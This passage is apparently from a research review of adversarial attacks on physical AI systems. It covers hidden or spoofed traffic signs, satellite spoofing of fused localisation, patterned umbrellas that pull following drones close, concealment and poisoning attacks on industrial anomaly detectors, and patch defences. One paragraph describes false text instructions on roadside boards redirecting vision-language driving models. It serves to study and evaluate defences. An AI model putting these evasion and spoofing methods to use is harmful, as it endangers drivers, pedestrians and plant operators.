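Hiding the sign in roughly 20% more of the frames raised the average violation rate from zero to about 70%. The original attack on YOLO v2 hid the sign in more frames than the redesigned attack on YOLO v5, but only the redesigned attack made the car run the stop line.

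The finding that the original attacks were harmless also depends on the planner braking hard, which shortens the stopping distance. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 35 miles per hour, that is about 20 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared and 36 metres at 3.4. The original attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations with hard braking, but with gentle braking it caused them in 20% of runs using Apollo's tracker settings and 50% using Autoware's.

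It also doesn't extend to pedestrians. A patterned T-shirt from earlier research, used without redesign, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs. The pattern may not have caused all of these collisions. With YOLO v2, every run at 30 and 35 miles per hour ended in a collision, and at those speeds a car using the same detector had already failed to stop reliably at ordinary signs. Without those runs, the figure is 31%.

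One assumption in the simulation probably favours the car. The software deleted each detection independently, at the miss rate for that distance, but real misses tend to come in long runs, which make a tracker drop an object.

### Traffic signs and production cars

Commercial products are harder to study because their makers keep the software secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested how widely such attacks work on cars sold to the public.

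The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Two could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs, and the cars showed the signs they read to the driver on a display. The researchers reproduced three published hiding attacks and prepared each on two public detectors, without access to the cars' software. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They drove past each altered sign three times and counted a drive as a success if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

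In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The other two involved the same car, and the attack hid the stop sign from it on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original studies had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original study, but it fooled none of these four.

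Wang, Xie and colleagues found a partial explanation in how the cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for a second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. A tracker, by comparison, usually forgets an object within three seconds. To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could store it. To create a false sign, it needs to succeed only once. If there are m such moments, and the attack works independently at each with probability x, the chances are:

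Hiding a sign: xᵐ

Creating a sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

For x = 0.5 and m = 5, an attack with a 50% chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds on 3% of approaches, while an attack with the same chance of creating a sign succeeds on 97%. The researchers applied a more detailed version of this calculation to the three hiding attacks, using outdoor measurements against detectors the attacker knew fully. The attacks hid the sign in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames, but their estimated success rates over a whole approach were 7%, 45% and 5%.

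Sign memory cannot fully explain the results, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car the attacks fooled had it. The cars' recognition models must also differ from the public detectors, and from each other, in ways that affect how well attacks transfer.

The results are better evidence that hiding attacks transfer poorly than that these cars are safe. Three failed drives are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63% for that combination. The tests also took place at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. Covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at that speed, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour, so each car had unusually many chances to store the sign. Most importantly, the researchers tried only hiding attacks on the cars. Using public detectors, they estimated the success of two transferred attacks from the same earlier study at 64% for creating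 a sign and 12% for hiding one. The 6.7% rate therefore does not show how often a false sign would fool the same cars.

### False satellite signals and fused localisation

Combining satellite navigation with other sensors should make a false satellite signal less dangerous. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested this by using an attack they called FusionRipper against Apollo's localisation software, which combines satellite positions, inertial measurements and lidar scans matched to a detailed map.

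The software uses a Kalman filter, which weights each reading by how certain it is. In one dimension, the filter updates its position like this:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the old estimate and R is the variance of the reading. The filter treats a reading as an outlier if (reading − old estimate)² / (P + R) exceeds 3.84. Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the satellite reading has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. Then K is 0.2, and the largest error that passes the test is 44 centimetres, which moves the estimate by 9 centimetres. If the estimate's standard deviation rises to 40 centimetres, K becomes 0.8, and the largest error that passes is 88 centimetres, which moves the estimate by 70 centimetres.

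Normally the lidar pulls the estimate back, because it supplies five positions for every satellite position. Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging sequence of false positions in each ten-second stretch of a real four-minute drive. In 76% of these stretches, even the worst sequence could not move the estimate by the 0.9 metres needed to put the car off a local road, but in 14% it moved the estimate by more than two metres. In those stretches the filter's uncertainty had grown, so the false positions shifted its estimate until the lidar's positions were too far away and the filter rejected them as outliers.

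In a synthetic drive without sensor noise, the worst false signal moved the estimate by less than 8 centimetres. Ordinary noise made the system vulnerable, so a noise-free simulation would have made it look safe, even though laboratory conditions often exaggerate an attack.

An attacker using FusionRipper can't see when the filter is uncertain, so they introduce a small constant error, watch from a following vehicle until the victim's car begins to drift, and then increase the error. Shen and colleagues tested the attack on six recorded drives, counting each possible starting moment as one attempt. If the attack could last two minutes, it put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every drive, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. On the drive where they compared it with random false positions, the random positions did so in 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts, respectively.

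The high figures depend on settings chosen separately for each drive after the fact. When the researchers chose the settings using other drives, average success fell to 84% and 81%. Five of the six drives also lacked the map that Apollo's lidar matching needs, so the researchers supplied perfect lidar positions instead, which should have made the attack harder. On those five drives, the fused system therefore did worse than the lidar alone would have.

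Shen and colleagues then included the car's steering response in their tests. Apollo steers to correct any drift in its estimated position, so a false shift to the right sends the real car to the left. With simulated steering added to one recorded drive, the attack still succeeded in 97% and 94% of attempts. In a simulator running the complete Apollo software, the car hit a barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Apollo's obstacle detection was working, but the software relied on localisation alone to keep the car in its lane.

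The researchers did not test the attack on a real vehicle, citing cost and legal restrictions on satellite spoofing. They also assumed that the following vehicle could measure the victim's position to within about six centimetres. When they tripled both this error and the error in the signal's reported uncertainty, success in their simulation fell to 84% and 74%. A vehicle such as X-Racer, which uses no satellite navigation, would not be vulnerable to this attack.

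### Drones that follow a person

Many camera drones can follow a person at a steady distance. A tracker draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The box's width is inversely proportional to the distance, so if an attack shrinks the box to r times its true width, the drone flies closer until it reaches r times its original distance, where the box is back to its original size. A drone that starts 12 metres away with r = 0.5 moves to 6 metres. If the attack shrinks the box further at close range, so that r is 0.25 at 6 metres, the drone continues to 3 metres.

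*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used this effect to pull drones towards a person holding a patterned umbrella. In tests on recorded video, patterns averaged a score of 54% on the tracker they were made for and 13% at best on other trackers. But a pattern that always halved the box would bring the drone to half its original distance and still score only 50% on this scale.

For the closed-loop test, the researchers built a drone but did not fly it, for safety. Instead, a person carried it towards the umbrella until the tracking box returned to its original size. They tested four trackers from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. In every trial, the attack brought the drone within 9 metres, which they give as the range of a net gun, but this is weak evidence because some trials started within that range. Bringing the drone within half a metre is a much better test. The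 umbrellas designed to work progressively as the drone approached achieved this in all seven trials for each of the two trackers they tried, while the simpler umbrellas never did. Carrying the drone on foot does not reproduce wind or flight dynamics.

Xie and colleagues also flew three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, whose software they did not know. The umbrella affected all three, and demonstrations ended in a capture or a crash. In one flight, the Mini 4 Pro descended at 2.5 metres per second while moving forward at 5 metres per second.

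Attacks succeeded on commercial drones, but most sign attacks on commercial cars failed, probably partly because the products use errors differently. A car that remembers a sign needs to detect it only briefly, whereas a drone keeps acting on the size of the latest box around the person it is following. The drone's distance control also depends on that one measurement from one camera. An independent distance sensor could show that the person had not moved away, if the software used it for following.

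### Learned driving policies

Some vehicles use one network to turn sensor data into a path or steering command, replacing much of the chain from detection to control. *UniAda* (2026) tested three such networks by adding the same barely visible change to every camera image. The steering errors were 6.6, 8.6 and 2.9 degrees larger than those caused by an earlier method.

These angles don't show whether a car would leave its lane. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres travels at 10 metres per second, and an attack turns its front wheels by 3 degrees. In one frame, lasting 0.05 seconds, the car moves about 2 millimetres sideways. If the error lasts for a second and nothing corrects it, the car moves almost a metre. Even when a network has no separate tracker, an attack on it has to persist, and the network may steer back in response to the next image.

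Scores from closed-loop tests need careful interpretation. *AD²* (2026) describes simulated attacks on two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, with a common score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits one pedestrian and then completes the route scores 50, which is higher than the 40 given to a car that stops safely after 40% of the route. A lower score under attack could therefore mean more collisions or only more unnecessary stops, so the two need to be counted separately to judge the danger.

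Learned policies can also fail without false sensor data. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), the driving networks UniAD and VAD did notably worse when nearby simulated cars behaved aggressively. In one case UniAD planned to swerve but still collided. A test of a sensor attack therefore needs a baseline run with the same traffic and no attack.

### Whether errors shrink or grow

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that fusion and path planning can amplify a perception error until the whole system fails. But Wang, Luo and colleagues found that the tracker and the planner's braking distance kept the original stop-sign attacks from causing such a failure. Both can be right, because the effect of the later stages depends on which error the attacker wants and how long it must last.

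A system that remembers earlier detections is harder to attack by hiding an object it has already seen, but easier to attack by creating a false one. Rejecting outliers protects an accurate estimate, but once the estimate is wrong, the same rule can reject correct measurements and preserve the error. Feedback corrects an error if another measurement reveals it. The camera drone's following software had no such measurement, so each correction brought the drone closer to the umbrella.

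A score for one component is therefore not a reliable upper limit on the danger. It is most misleading when it averages over distances or moments that differ greatly in importance. For a stopping task, the useful figures are how often the detector misses the object in the last few seconds before the car must brake, and how long each run of misses lasts. For localisation, the useful figure is the largest error that the other sensors fail to correct. Researchers could calculate these figures from many existing recordings without building a full vehicle.

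The system-level evidence is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. One group at the University of California, Irvine, produced the stop-sign, commercial-car, FusionRipper and drone studies. Their results are mixed, so a simple bias towards alarming findings is unlikely, but other laboratories would need to repeat them. None of the four studies tested a camera-lidar detector on a moving vehicle that could respond to the attack.

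### Language models and human operators

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues name DriveVLM and CarLLaVA among the vision-language models that now help vehicles to plan. These models process images and text together and may read words in the scene as well as recognise objects. A false instruction on a roadside board could then change the vehicle's plan without the attacker hiding or moving anything. Lidar would not expose the deception, because the board is a real object. The designer also cannot make the model ignore all text, since a genuine sign may announce that a bridge is closed.

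This attack is more like creating a false traffic sign than hiding a real one, because a single reading might be enough if the model keeps the instruction in memory. A fair test would also use the same board with harmless text, and would record what the vehicle does as well as what the model writes. A separate collision check might stop the vehicle from hitting an obstacle, but it would not prevent a wrong turn onto an empty road. None of the closed-loop studies above tested this.

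Many systems leave the decision to a person, who may notice that something is wrong. The Mini 4 Pro's remote control showed the tracking box shrinking onto a small part of the umbrella, so an attentive pilot could have seen the attack but would have had little time to respond. At 5 metres per second the drone covers 10 metres in two seconds, and Shen and colleagues put an average driver's reaction time at over two seconds.

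An operator also protects best against an attack when they have information that the attacker has not corrupted. A driver whose display fails to show a stop sign can still see the sign through the windscreen, but a remote operator may have only the image that misled the software. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack produces a false recommendation in 20% of encounters. An operator with an independent view might reject three quarters of these, leaving a wrong action in 5% of encounters. An operator who sees only the corrupted image might reject a quarter, leaving a wrong action in 15%.

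Distrust can also lead operators to reject correct recommendations. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are false, an operator who rejects three quarters of the false ones and a tenth of the correct ones prevents about 38 errors but also rejects 95 correct recommendations. An experiment on operators therefore has to measure both kinds of rejection. The commercial-car study recorded what the display showed but not what drivers did. Xie and colleagues recruited 200 people to study how conspicuous the umbrella patterns were, not how a pilot would respond when the drone began to approach.

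## Experiments on industrial control and inspection systems

An attack on an industrial plant usually comes through its network, and the physical effects may take hours to appear. In a water plant, controllers near the equipment read the sensors and open valves or start pumps in response. They also send the readings to a supervisory computer, where an anomaly detector checks whether the plant is behaving normally. If the detector raises an alarm, an operator decides whether to investigate, override a controller or stop the process.

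Physical laws relate the readings of different sensors. If a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres takes in 3 cubic metres of water an hour and releases 2, its level must rise by 10 centimetres an hour. An attacker who wants it to overflow unnoticed can freeze the level reading, but must then also falsify a flow reading to make the two consistent. If the water is two metres below the rim, the tank takes 20 hours to overflow, which leaves time for someone to look inside, whereas a driver facing a phantom truck has only seconds to react.

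### How a learned detector raises an alarm

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Engineers train it only on readings from normal operation, so it reproduces normal combinations of readings well and unusual ones badly. The software compares each reported reading r with the network's version v and averages the squared differences over all n sensors:

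ε = (1/n) × sum of (r − v)²

The detector raises an alarm if the error ε, averaged over the last few time steps, exceeds a threshold. The threshold was set so that 99.5% of the errors on the training data fell below it. This is a residual test like the one for power grids, with a neural network in place of the grid equations.

For example, if readings run from 0 to 1 and one of 40 sensors differs from the network's version by 0.4 while the others match exactly, ε is 0.4²/40 = 0.004. With 400 sensors, the same difference gives an ε of only 0.0004, which ordinary noise could more easily hide.

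### Hiding an attack by altering some of the sensors

Erba and colleagues used two water-distribution datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulation with 43 sensors, and WADI from a real, small-scale network in Singapore, where they used 82 sensors. They measured recall, the share of time steps during an attack that the detector flags. Before any concealment, the detector already missed 40% of these time steps on BATADAL (recall 0.60) and 32% on WADI (recall 0.68).

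They tried three ways of hiding the attacks. In a replay, the attacker sends normal readings from an earlier day. A white-box attacker searches for false values that bring ε below the threshold. A black-box attacker trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data and uses it to make suspicious readings look normal. The table shows the recall that remained:

| Sensors altered | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
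|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, four chosen | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, those of one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, four chosen | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, those of one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

On WADI, limiting the white-box attacker to four sensors made little difference. The researchers picked the sensors that the unrestricted attack had changed most often, which favours the attacker. But an attacker who had taken over one controller and could alter only the sensors connected to it did equally well. On BATADAL the limit mattered more, and with two sensors the white-box attack only reduced recall from 0.60 to 0.52.

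Partial replay often made the attack easier to detect. When the attacker replayed 25 of BATADAL's 43 sensors, recall rose to 0.94, because old readings from some sensors contradicted current readings from the rest. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors. Their own results include exceptions, such as recall falling to 0.36 when the attacker replayed all the sensors of one BATADAL controller. The consistency of the replayed readings with the other sensors' readings seems to matter more than the number of sensors replayed.

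The researchers also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and manipulated the testbed's equipment in five ways. The detector flagged four of the manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when the researchers concealed them with the white-box or black-box method. The black-box method was fast enough for live use, since it needed about 5 milliseconds to compute each set of false readings and the plant supplied new readings every 10 seconds. However, this test assumed an attacker who could alter every sensor, and the researchers simulated the alteration instead of breaking into the network. The results for attackers who could alter only a few sensors come only from datasets.

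### Later evidence on concealment

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) supports the finding that false readings have to be consistent with each other. It reviews recent attacks and explains that detectors reject changes that ignore the links between channels. According to the paper, nobody has measured how much a strict conservation law, such as the water balance in the tank, would limit the attacker's choices.

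*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) questions whether attackers can fully conceal such an attack. In its simulated plant, the attacker relied on a slightly inaccurate model of the process. One detector raised an alarm soon after the attack began. Another, which adds up small deviations over time, detected it much later and by a narrow margin, although even a late alarm may leave time to act in a slow process.

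In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) experimented on a small physical liquid-mixing plant with commercial controllers and network hardware. Their software learned by trial and error to time small disturbances that wear out equipment and spoil the product. It reduced the recall of neural detectors by 17% to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about them, by 29% to 69% with partial knowledge and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. The last figure, which assumes full knowledge, is the least relevant to an outside attacker. The researchers did not test detectors that check physical rules, which might respond to different signs.

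### The same detectors on a simulator and a real plant

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested whether results from a simulator hold on a real plant. He ran 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard 53-channel simulation of a chemical plant, and on 143-channel recordings from a real liquid-sodium test loop. He added the same kinds of false changes to both datasets, scaled to each channel's usual range. He limited the detectors to false alarms on at most 0.1% of normal readings, or about three a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds.

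The table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged. Classical detectors use statistical methods, such as checking how far readings deviate from their usual correlations.

| False change | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
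| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Replay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors did much worse on the plant, while the best classical detector kept a perfect score on five of the seven changes that Blakely could apply to both processes. This comparison somewhat favours the classical group, because it had four detectors and the neural group had two, and no detector was tuned for either process. The plant also ran steadily almost all the time, and Blakely expects neural detectors to do better during start-up and shutdown, when normal readings change a great deal. The two processes differ in more than being simulated or real, so the experiment can't show that simulation itself caused the gap.

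None of the detectors caught Blakely's replay, which replaced normal readings from a steady process with older normal readings, so there was no misbehaviour for the other sensors to pick up. Erba and colleagues found that partial replay sets off alarms, but they used it to hide a process that was already misbehaving, and the untouched sensors still showed the misbehaviour. Blakely also did not adapt his false changes to the detectors, whereas a real attacker might.

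### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also corrupt the stored data that a detector uses to learn what is normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using data from SWaT, a small water-treatment testbed in Singapore. According to *SRLR* (2025), SWaT has six treatment stages and 51 sensors and actuators, and its records cover seven normal days and four days with attacks.

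Ozbek and colleagues added attack readings to the normal training data of 11 detectors and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector misses few attacks and raises few false alarms. With additions equal to 1% of the training data, the F1 of the best detector, a neural network that examines sequences of readings, fell from 0.881 to 0.440. A statistical detector based on correlations started at 0.813 and never lost more than 0.045, but when trained on clean data it missed 31% of attack readings, compared with 20% for the neural network.

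The experiment probably exaggerates the damage. Ozbek and colleagues drew the added readings at random from the same attack period as the test readings, so a detector could learn to accept one moment of an attack and then be tested on almost the same moment. To do as much damage, an attacker who corrupted last year's archive would have to predict next year's attack that closely.

### What a false alarm costs

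Attacks make up about 12% of the readings in SWaT's attack period, which makes alarms look far more reliable than they would be in a working plant. If a detector flagged 70% of attack readings and 1% of normal ones, about 91% of the readings it flagged in SWaT would be genuine attacks, compared with fewer than 1% in a plant under attack for one hour a year.

A false alarm in a plant can halt production for days, so an attacker could do damage simply by triggering alarms. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) draws on interviews with 19 people, including security researchers and engineers at steel and water plants. It warns that most detectors cannot tell a broken sensor from an attack, so a fault could shut down whole units at great cost. In Erba and colleagues' live test, the detector raised two ten-minute false alarms during seven hours of normal operation, a rate of about seven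 a day.

*DAICS* (2020) relies on a technician to recognise false alarms so that the detector can adjust, but acknowledges that too many false alarms would overwhelm them. Too few alarms create a different problem. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes operators of highly automated plants who spend long periods monitoring and then suddenly have to intervene when an alarm sounds.

Detectors that use physical rules may do better. After a 2017 event at which several teams attacked SWaT, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reported no false alarms from two such detectors during normal plant operation. The rules could not distinguish a fault from an attack, and a complete set of rules is easier to write for a small testbed than for a refinery.

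### Inspection cameras, maintenance models and factory robots

*Machine Beats Machine* (2022) studied camera-based product inspection using 1,194 images of a shaver part from a Philips factory in the Netherlands, some of them altered in software. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) applied four standard attack methods to inspection models and considered an attacker who had taken over the camera. Both studies used image files rather than altered products on a moving line.

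This limitation matters less here than for road vehicles. An inspection camera usually views its product from a fixed distance under constant light, so an attacker who controls the data link could deliver almost exactly the image tested in the laboratory. The factory can still check products by hand. If an attack lets every defect through and 2% of parts are defective, checking 100 random parts has an 87% chance of finding at least one defect.

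Predictive maintenance estimates how long a machine can run before it needs repair. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (2020) altered sensor data for turbofan engines, and in one case the predicted remaining life rose by 14% or 20%, depending on the attack. If an airline services an engine when the prediction falls to 20 flights, a 20% overestimate means the engine has about 17 flights left, so the usual safety margin might cover the error. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021), attacks reduced the accuracy of all but one of several models that judge a bearing's condition. Neither result shows that a machine would fail. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), no earlier study had traced such an attack through an AI agent to the maintenance order it issues.

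In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a real hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. Software predicted the condition of four components, while a detector checked whether the channels agreed. The detector flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. They also examined combinations of one component with one to four channels. In 64.7% of these combinations, a small coordinated change could alter the prediction without affecting the detector's residuals. This resembles undetectable false-data attacks on power grids.

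The detector condensed 85 features of the data into eight residuals. Versions with four or fewer residuals were blind in at least 98.9% of combinations, while one that kept all 85 features had no complete blind spot. An attacker who can make more independent adjustments than there are residuals can always find a small change that cancels out in the residuals. Chebolu and colleagues altered the recordings in software, and most of their attacks assumed full knowledge of the models.

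There is less evidence on mobile robots in factories and warehouses. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022), a review, found that almost all lidar spoofing research had targeted outdoor vehicles. In the closest physical test, Nagata and colleagues aimed false laser pulses at a moving rig with a lidar and an inertial unit. In nearly 100% of trials, the attack caused errors in the path calculated by three localisation programs, but they did not measure how a working robot would behave. A warehouse robot with the same error might enter the wrong aisle, but a separate obstacle sensor could still prevent a collision.

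### How well small testbeds stand for full plants

Researchers use testbeds because attacks could damage a real plant and because companies fear that sharing data would reveal trade secrets or weaknesses, according to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021). *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (2026) still lists the lack of realistic and varied data as one of the field's main gaps.

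Testbed experiments are good evidence that an attack is feasible on real controllers and within real time limits, but much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed elsewhere. WADI is small and repetitive, and Erba and colleagues suggest that 16 hours of intercepted data might be enough to learn its behaviour. A large plant whose operation varies with product and season would take longer to learn, for both attacker and defender. But its greater number of sensors could help the attacker, because a detector that averages over all of them gives less weight to each discrepancy.

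Detection rates have so far not carried over well from artificial tests to real plants. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports that trial deployments fall short of results from artificial scenarios, possibly because each plant needs its own training data and there is too little of it. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes learned detectors as largely unvalidated on real industrial data. Blakely's experiment is slightly more encouraging about comparisons between detectors. At three false alarms a day, about 78% of the detector pairs he could rank kept the same order on the simulator and the plant, although with so few detectors this could partly be chance. A testbed may therefore help an engineer choose which detectors to try, but only a trial on the plant's own data can show how many attacks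 they would miss there.

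## Trials of defences

A defence can act at the sensor, inside the recognition model, in the comparison between sensors, or in the software that controls the machine. It usually has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking, such as lower accuracy, delays or needless stops. The protection measured in a test depends heavily on whether the attacker knew about the defence.

### Adversarial training and feature denoising

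Tu and colleagues tried to protect the camera-lidar detector they had attacked with an object on a vehicle's roof. Designing a new object for every step of adversarial training would have taken too long, so they kept one object and improved it five times for each update of the detector. They then added feature denoising, in which extra layers blend each image feature with similar features elsewhere in the picture.

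On the XENITH dataset, adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 49.8% to 15.0%, and adding denoising cut it to 10.8%. Average precision on unaltered data fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.840. A random object counted as a successful attack in 9.2% of attempts against the undefended detector, so the attack's design may account for little of the remaining 10.8%. But most of the remaining successes were false objects, which the defended detector reported in 7.5% of attempts, compared with 4.2% when a random object was used against the undefended detector. The defended detector missed only 3.6% of vehicles.

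Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a camera detector trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel. Under attacks of that kind, its average precision for detecting people stayed above 0.93, compared with 0.96 without an attack. A patch reduced it to 0.55 and a patterned T-shirt to 0.10.

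### Finding and removing patches

A patch filter looks for suspicious areas of an image and blurs them or blacks them out before the detector runs. Some filters look for unusually strong contrast or disorder, and others use a network trained to recognise patches or the normal appearance of a scene.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine such filters using 94 patches and 11 detectors. Without a filter, the patches reduced average precision in detecting people to 0.31. The best filter, NutNet, raised it to 0.77 and took 71 milliseconds per image. PAD did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, during which a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second would cover 450 metres.

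The worst case matters more to an attacker than the average, because the attacker can choose the patch. NutNet's lowest score for any combination of detector and attack was 0.56. Zmask, another filter, averaged 0.57, and its lowest score was 0.06.

The researchers also photographed 30 printed patches with a phone at distances of 3 to 9 metres. Most filters that had worked on image files also worked on these photographs. PAD performed worse than several others because it mistook people for patches and removed them. A filter can therefore cause the error it is supposed to prevent, and an attacker might try to trigger this error.

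### Why defences fail after publication

Researchers often test a filter by computing a patch against the undefended detector and then switching the filter on. This measures how well the filter works against an attacker who doesn't know it exists, and the result can be misleading. In Zheng and colleagues' main comparison, SAC, a filter that uses a trained network to outline patches, roughly doubled average precision, from 0.31 to 0.61. But a much less visible patch, described in *IAP* (2025), succeeded in 100% of attempts against SAC, while none of the other patches compared exceeded 11.6%.

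Researchers can overestimate a defence even when they test it by attacking the defended system. Most attacks search for a damaging change by following the gradient, or slope, of the model's loss. If a filter rounds pixel values, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so the slope is zero and the search stalls. The system looks robust, but an attacker who estimates the slope in another way may still defeat it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that seven of nine defences presented at one conference relied on this effect. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the developers had tried to test them with attacks tailored to each defence.

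An adaptive evaluation gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and attacks the model and the defence together. If the defence detects attacks by a particular sign, the attack must also try to suppress that sign. If a step in the system has no useful gradient, the evaluator calculates the attack using an approximation of that step, then measures success on the real system. Simple checks can reveal that the search for an attack has failed. For instance, allowing a larger change should never make the attack weaker, and an attacker who may change the whole image should always succeed. The evaluator tries several attacks and reports the most damaging one.

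Zhang and colleagues followed this approach when testing their own filter, ASD, which splits the image into coarse and fine detail and blurs areas where the detail is unusually strong. One attack followed the gradient through the filter and detector together, another also penalised strong detail, and a third limited the contrast of the patch. Without adversarial training, average precision with ASD was about 0.72 under each of the first two attacks and 0.59 under the third. With adversarial training, it was at least 0.88 under all three.

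The table compares ordinary attacks from Zheng and colleagues with adaptive attacks from Zhang and colleagues, scored by average precision in detecting people. Each column has its own baseline because the two groups used different detectors, and Zhang and colleagues' detector had undergone adversarial training.

| Filter | Ordinary patches | Adaptive patch | Adaptive T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
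| SAC | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| LGS | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| NAPGuard | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| ASD | – | 0.88 | 0.62 |

SAC gave no protection once the attacker took it into account. ASD did best, with almost no loss of accuracy in detecting people in unaltered images. On a broader set of objects, however, mean average precision fell from 0.374 to 0.349. ASD also runs the detector four times per image.

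ASD's lead over other defences needs confirmation from another group. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who avoids strong detail can make only small changes to the pixels, which adversarial training can handle. But they prove only the converse, that small pixel changes produce weak detail. Large changes can produce weak detail too, since a large area of uniform colour contains almost no detail even if its colour is completely wrong.

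The results for PAD also call for caution. Zheng and colleagues found that it withstood their adaptive attack, which they attribute to the difficulty of following gradients through its large segmentation model. Athalye and colleagues exposed a similar weakness in earlier defences.

### Certified protection and the real threat

A certificate still holds when attacks improve, but only within its assumptions. PatchCleanser, the usual benchmark, covers parts of an image with masks and classifies what remains. The masks overlap so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, no single patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. This is because a wrong answer caused by the patch changes when a second mask covers the patch, while the right answer stays the same under any second mask.

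Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser, a defence that masks parts of the image, certified only 4.8% of images for one ordinary sign classifier and 1.7% for another against patches covering 2.4% of the picture. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so no classifier can distinguish 30 from 80. Training the first network on masked signs raised its certified share to 60.0%. Accuracy on clean images was 93.7% with the defence, compared with 99.2% for the ordinary network without it.

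The defended network also correctly classified 85.7% of images with actual adversarial patches. Those patches targeted the undefended network, so a better attack could lower its accuracy, but not below the certified 60.0%. The method needs 666 classifications per image, or about 20,000 a second for a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% with far fewer classifications, but its voting rule seems to let some patches change the result. Until someone resolves this, 62.1% is the safer figure. The rule accepts the label that appears exactly as often as the number of masks hiding the patch, and otherwise takes the majority. Suppose six of 20 masks hide the patch and give "truck". If the patch makes 13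 of the other images read "car" and one still reads "truck", the count for "truck" is seven, so the rule returns the majority label, "car".

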